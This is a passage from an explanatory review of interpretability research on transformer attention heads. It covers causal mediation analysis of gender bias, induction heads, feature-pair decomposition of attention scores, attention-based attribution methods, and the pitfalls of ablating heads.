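and then changed "she" to "he". The total effect is the relative change in $y$. For the indirect effect through a head, they kept "she" in the text but gave the head the attention weights, from the pronoun to the other words, that it would have had with "he":

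$$\text{total} = \frac{y_{\text{he}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{she, weights from he}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1$$

For the direct effect, they changed the pronoun but held the head's attention weights at their original values. Suppose $y$ is 0.5 with "she" and 0.75 with "he", a total effect of 0.5. If $y$ rises to 0.6 when the pronoun stays "she" but one head gets its attention weights from "he", the indirect effect through that head is 0.2.

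In the small GPT-2, ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads had effects in the opposite direction, which partly cancelled those of the ten. Changing several heads together had about the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, so the heads seem to work mostly independently. In every GPT-2 model except the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the attention weights than through everything else.

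One of the three heads with the largest effects was the head that Vig had singled out by eye. It attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. Another attends to the words just after that person, so someone scanning the pictures for a line from "she" to "nurse" would probably have missed it.

The effects are modest and depend on which prompts are counted. The main results for the small GPT-2 use 87 of 160 prompts, because Vig and colleagues dropped those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The average total effect was 0.25 on the selected prompts and 0.12 on all 160. Bigger models showed larger effects, up to 1.05 on the selected prompts in the largest GPT-2. For BERT, whether the effect looked concentrated depended on how they scored continuations of several words.

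### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention map shows where a head attends but not what its value and output matrices write, so an explanation of a head has to cover both.

Researchers have such an account for induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head at the next "Mrs" attends to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

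In small models without feedforward layers, the mechanism takes three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about it. The vector at "Dursley" then records that the previous word was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches this record in the key at "Dursley", so "Dursley" gets a large weight.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices turn the vector at "Dursley" into a higher logit for "Dursley".

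The first step needs a head in an earlier layer, and models with one layer never formed induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues let each key include information from the previous token, which makes the earlier head unnecessary, one-layer models became better at using earlier text too. The mechanism also predicts a mistake. While induction heads were forming during training, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

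They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. In small models without feedforward layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this gain. They call the evidence for small models with feedforward layers suggestive, and they ran no ablations on their full-scale models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to models with up to 3 billion parameters on an artificial sequence task. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and the largest model did much worse than it had with them. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

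Attention heads with similar patterns can have different outputs. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats text word for word scored 0.75 for attending to the expected token and 0.89 for copying it. A head that matches words across English, French and German scored 0.85 and 0.20 on the same measures. The two heads would look alike on an attention map of repeated random tokens, but the second raises the logits of the tokens it attends to much less. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the second head's output further.

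Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, report induction over the differences between numbers, using sequences in which the steps repeat but no number does. They patched the vector that held the relevant step, along with the query at the end of the text, into a run on a sequence made up only of 100s. The model then gave more probability to 100 plus the step, an answer that belongs to neither original sequence. This is good evidence that the model retrieved the step and added it, but the test used only 100 sequences, all of which the model had already completed correctly. Over the full set of 10,000, the model's average error was 4.3, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number, so the mechanism may often fail.

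### Explaining an attention score with pairs of features

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier diagrams of the model's computation showed that the answer came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigate this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by first identifying the attention heads that matter and then dividing their attention scores into parts.

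They use sparse autoencoders to represent the vector at each position as a sum of features. Suppose feature $s$ at the earlier position has activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and feature $t$ at the later position has activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$. A head with value matrix $V$, output matrix $O$ and attention weight $\alpha$ between the two positions then contributes

$$\alpha \, a_s a_t \, (v_t^\top O V v_s)$$

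to the connection between the features. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based measure, this product takes account of whether the head writes in the direction that the later feature uses.

The attention score before the softmax is a dot product of a query and a key, both of which are linear in the features. If the features have activations $a_m$ and directions $u_m$ at the query position, and $b_n$ and $w_n$ at the key position, the score is

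$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \, u_m^\top W_{QK} w_n$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features.

For the second "Aunt", the main pairs matched any name and, more specifically, names of aunts and uncles. In a made-up example, "Sally" gets 3 from the pairs for aunts and uncles, 1.5 from the pairs for any name and −0.5 from everything else, for a total score of 4. If the only other token, "sad", scores 1, "Sally" gets 95% of the weight. Without the pairs for aunts and uncles, both tokens score 1 and each gets half the weight. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

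They also asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. They found no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow". Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of both groups shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

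The method explains the score for one pair of tokens, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. The autoencoder's errors hide some steps too. Two other projects look for the features behind attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for low-dimensional features that earlier components write and that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B among interpretable parts of the queries and keys.

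Anthropic has added this kind of analysis to a visualisation tool. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows a head's attention on examples from a large dataset and lists the feature pairs behind any weight the user selects. In one text about Zambia, a head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". On a map labelled only with words, this link would have looked like noise, but an earlier head had copied Zambian features to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. The head seems to connect places that do not belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences, it attended more from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list than to any of the country's own cities.

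### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to improve models by redirecting their attention. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models keep track of context, so they added a constant to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers. Adding the largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's exponential in the softmax by 7.4. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B, but the models' results did not consistently improve.

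| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better on average at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 worse at 40–90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya call their finding of harm to the largest model preliminary because it rests on two seeds. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions apart, so the rise may have been weaker at the longer distances where they also found no benefit. They tested only English Wikipedia text and models with at most 3.2 billion parameters that were not trained to follow instructions. They also do not define the percentage points in these results. The only degradation they define as a percentage is the decline in attention with distance, which does not measure how well a model predicts.

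They conclude that average attention describes a model's computation but does not determine it. Their evidence is a test in which the model must rank the right name above three others. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say the decline in attention would lead one to expect the opposite. But the test does not support their conclusion, because attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model that kept more of its attention did better.

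The experiment with added attention is still a good reason not to assume that more attention is better. It provides less evidence about individual heads. An induction head has to put its weight on one particular token, and extra weight on every comma is more likely to disrupt it than to help.

### Attention as a cheap signal

A model computes attention weights every time it runs, so a score based on them needs no gradients or repeated deletions. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for input tokens that receive a large weight from the latest position in layer after layer. If $m_l$ is the largest weight that any head in layer $l$ gives a token, the token's score is

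$$\prod_l (0.8\, m_l + 0.2)$$

The 0.2 prevents a single layer from reducing the score to zero. In a model with two layers, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.36, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.26. The method also takes the attention on words the model has already written and spreads it evenly over the input.

The score was tested on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in a passage. The first column of results shows how well each method ranks the words of the correct answer. The second compares perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, after deleting the least important words and after deleting the most important ones.

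| Method | Finding the answer (higher is better) | Deletion test (more negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | −0.039 |
| AtMan, which alters attention and measures the effect | 0.315 | −0.021 |
| AttnLRP, a gradient-based method | 0.565 | −0.126 |
| Lan and colleagues' score | 0.601 | −0.118 |

Lan and colleagues report 22% less memory use and 30% lower latency, with faithfulness close to that of more complex techniques. The deletion test supports the faithfulness claim, since their score nearly matches AttnLRP's. The first column is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a method can score well there by highlighting the right answer, regardless of what the model used. It also takes each method's best result from any step of the model's reply, and a user who didn't know the answer could not tell which step that was. The formula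 ignores the value vectors and does not exclude attention sinks.

The task also suits attention, because the model has to find a few words in a passage. On other tasks, attention scores had mixed results in erasure tests by Huang and Chan and by Basu and Chakraborty. Attention is therefore a reasonable way to choose which words to examine first, if someone then changes those words to test their effect.

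### How interventions can mislead

Zero ablation can put a model in a state it never reaches by itself. For example, a head might add almost the same large vector at every position, like the broadcast heads in vision transformers. Later layers may depend on that vector, so setting it to zero could do a lot of damage even though the head carries almost no information about the particular text. Mean ablation would leave the vector almost unchanged and show little effect. Kadem and Zheng note that mean ablation reduces the risk of unusual activations, but an average can be unnatural too. If a head writes one vector for singular subjects and its opposite for plural ones, the average is close to zero, which the head may never write.

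Other heads can also compensate when one is removed. In the earlier example, the head contributed 2.0 to the preference for "is". If removing it causes a later head to contribute an extra 1.5, the logit difference falls only from 3.0 to 2.5, and the first head seems to matter much less than it did. Kamath and colleagues think this happened with "Aunt Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to change the answer, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed.

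When researchers remove a head, they can hold the other heads fixed to better estimate what it contributed to the original run, or let them respond to better estimate what the model would do without it. Kadem and Zheng cite a 2019 study that tested BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little. Such a result is useful to an engineer who wants to remove heads, but it does not show that the intact model doesn't use them.

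Ablating a whole head can also disrupt several functions at once. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also joins the two tokens of years such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. Ablating it to study line breaks would disrupt all three functions, and a test using only text with fixed line widths would not reveal the effect on the other two.

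Even within one task, the important heads can change with the arrangement of the input. Li, Khargonekar and Shen chose eight heads for one ordering of their symbols and patched the same heads under another. On a scale where 1 means that patching reproduces the effect perfectly and 0 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone, the results ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.
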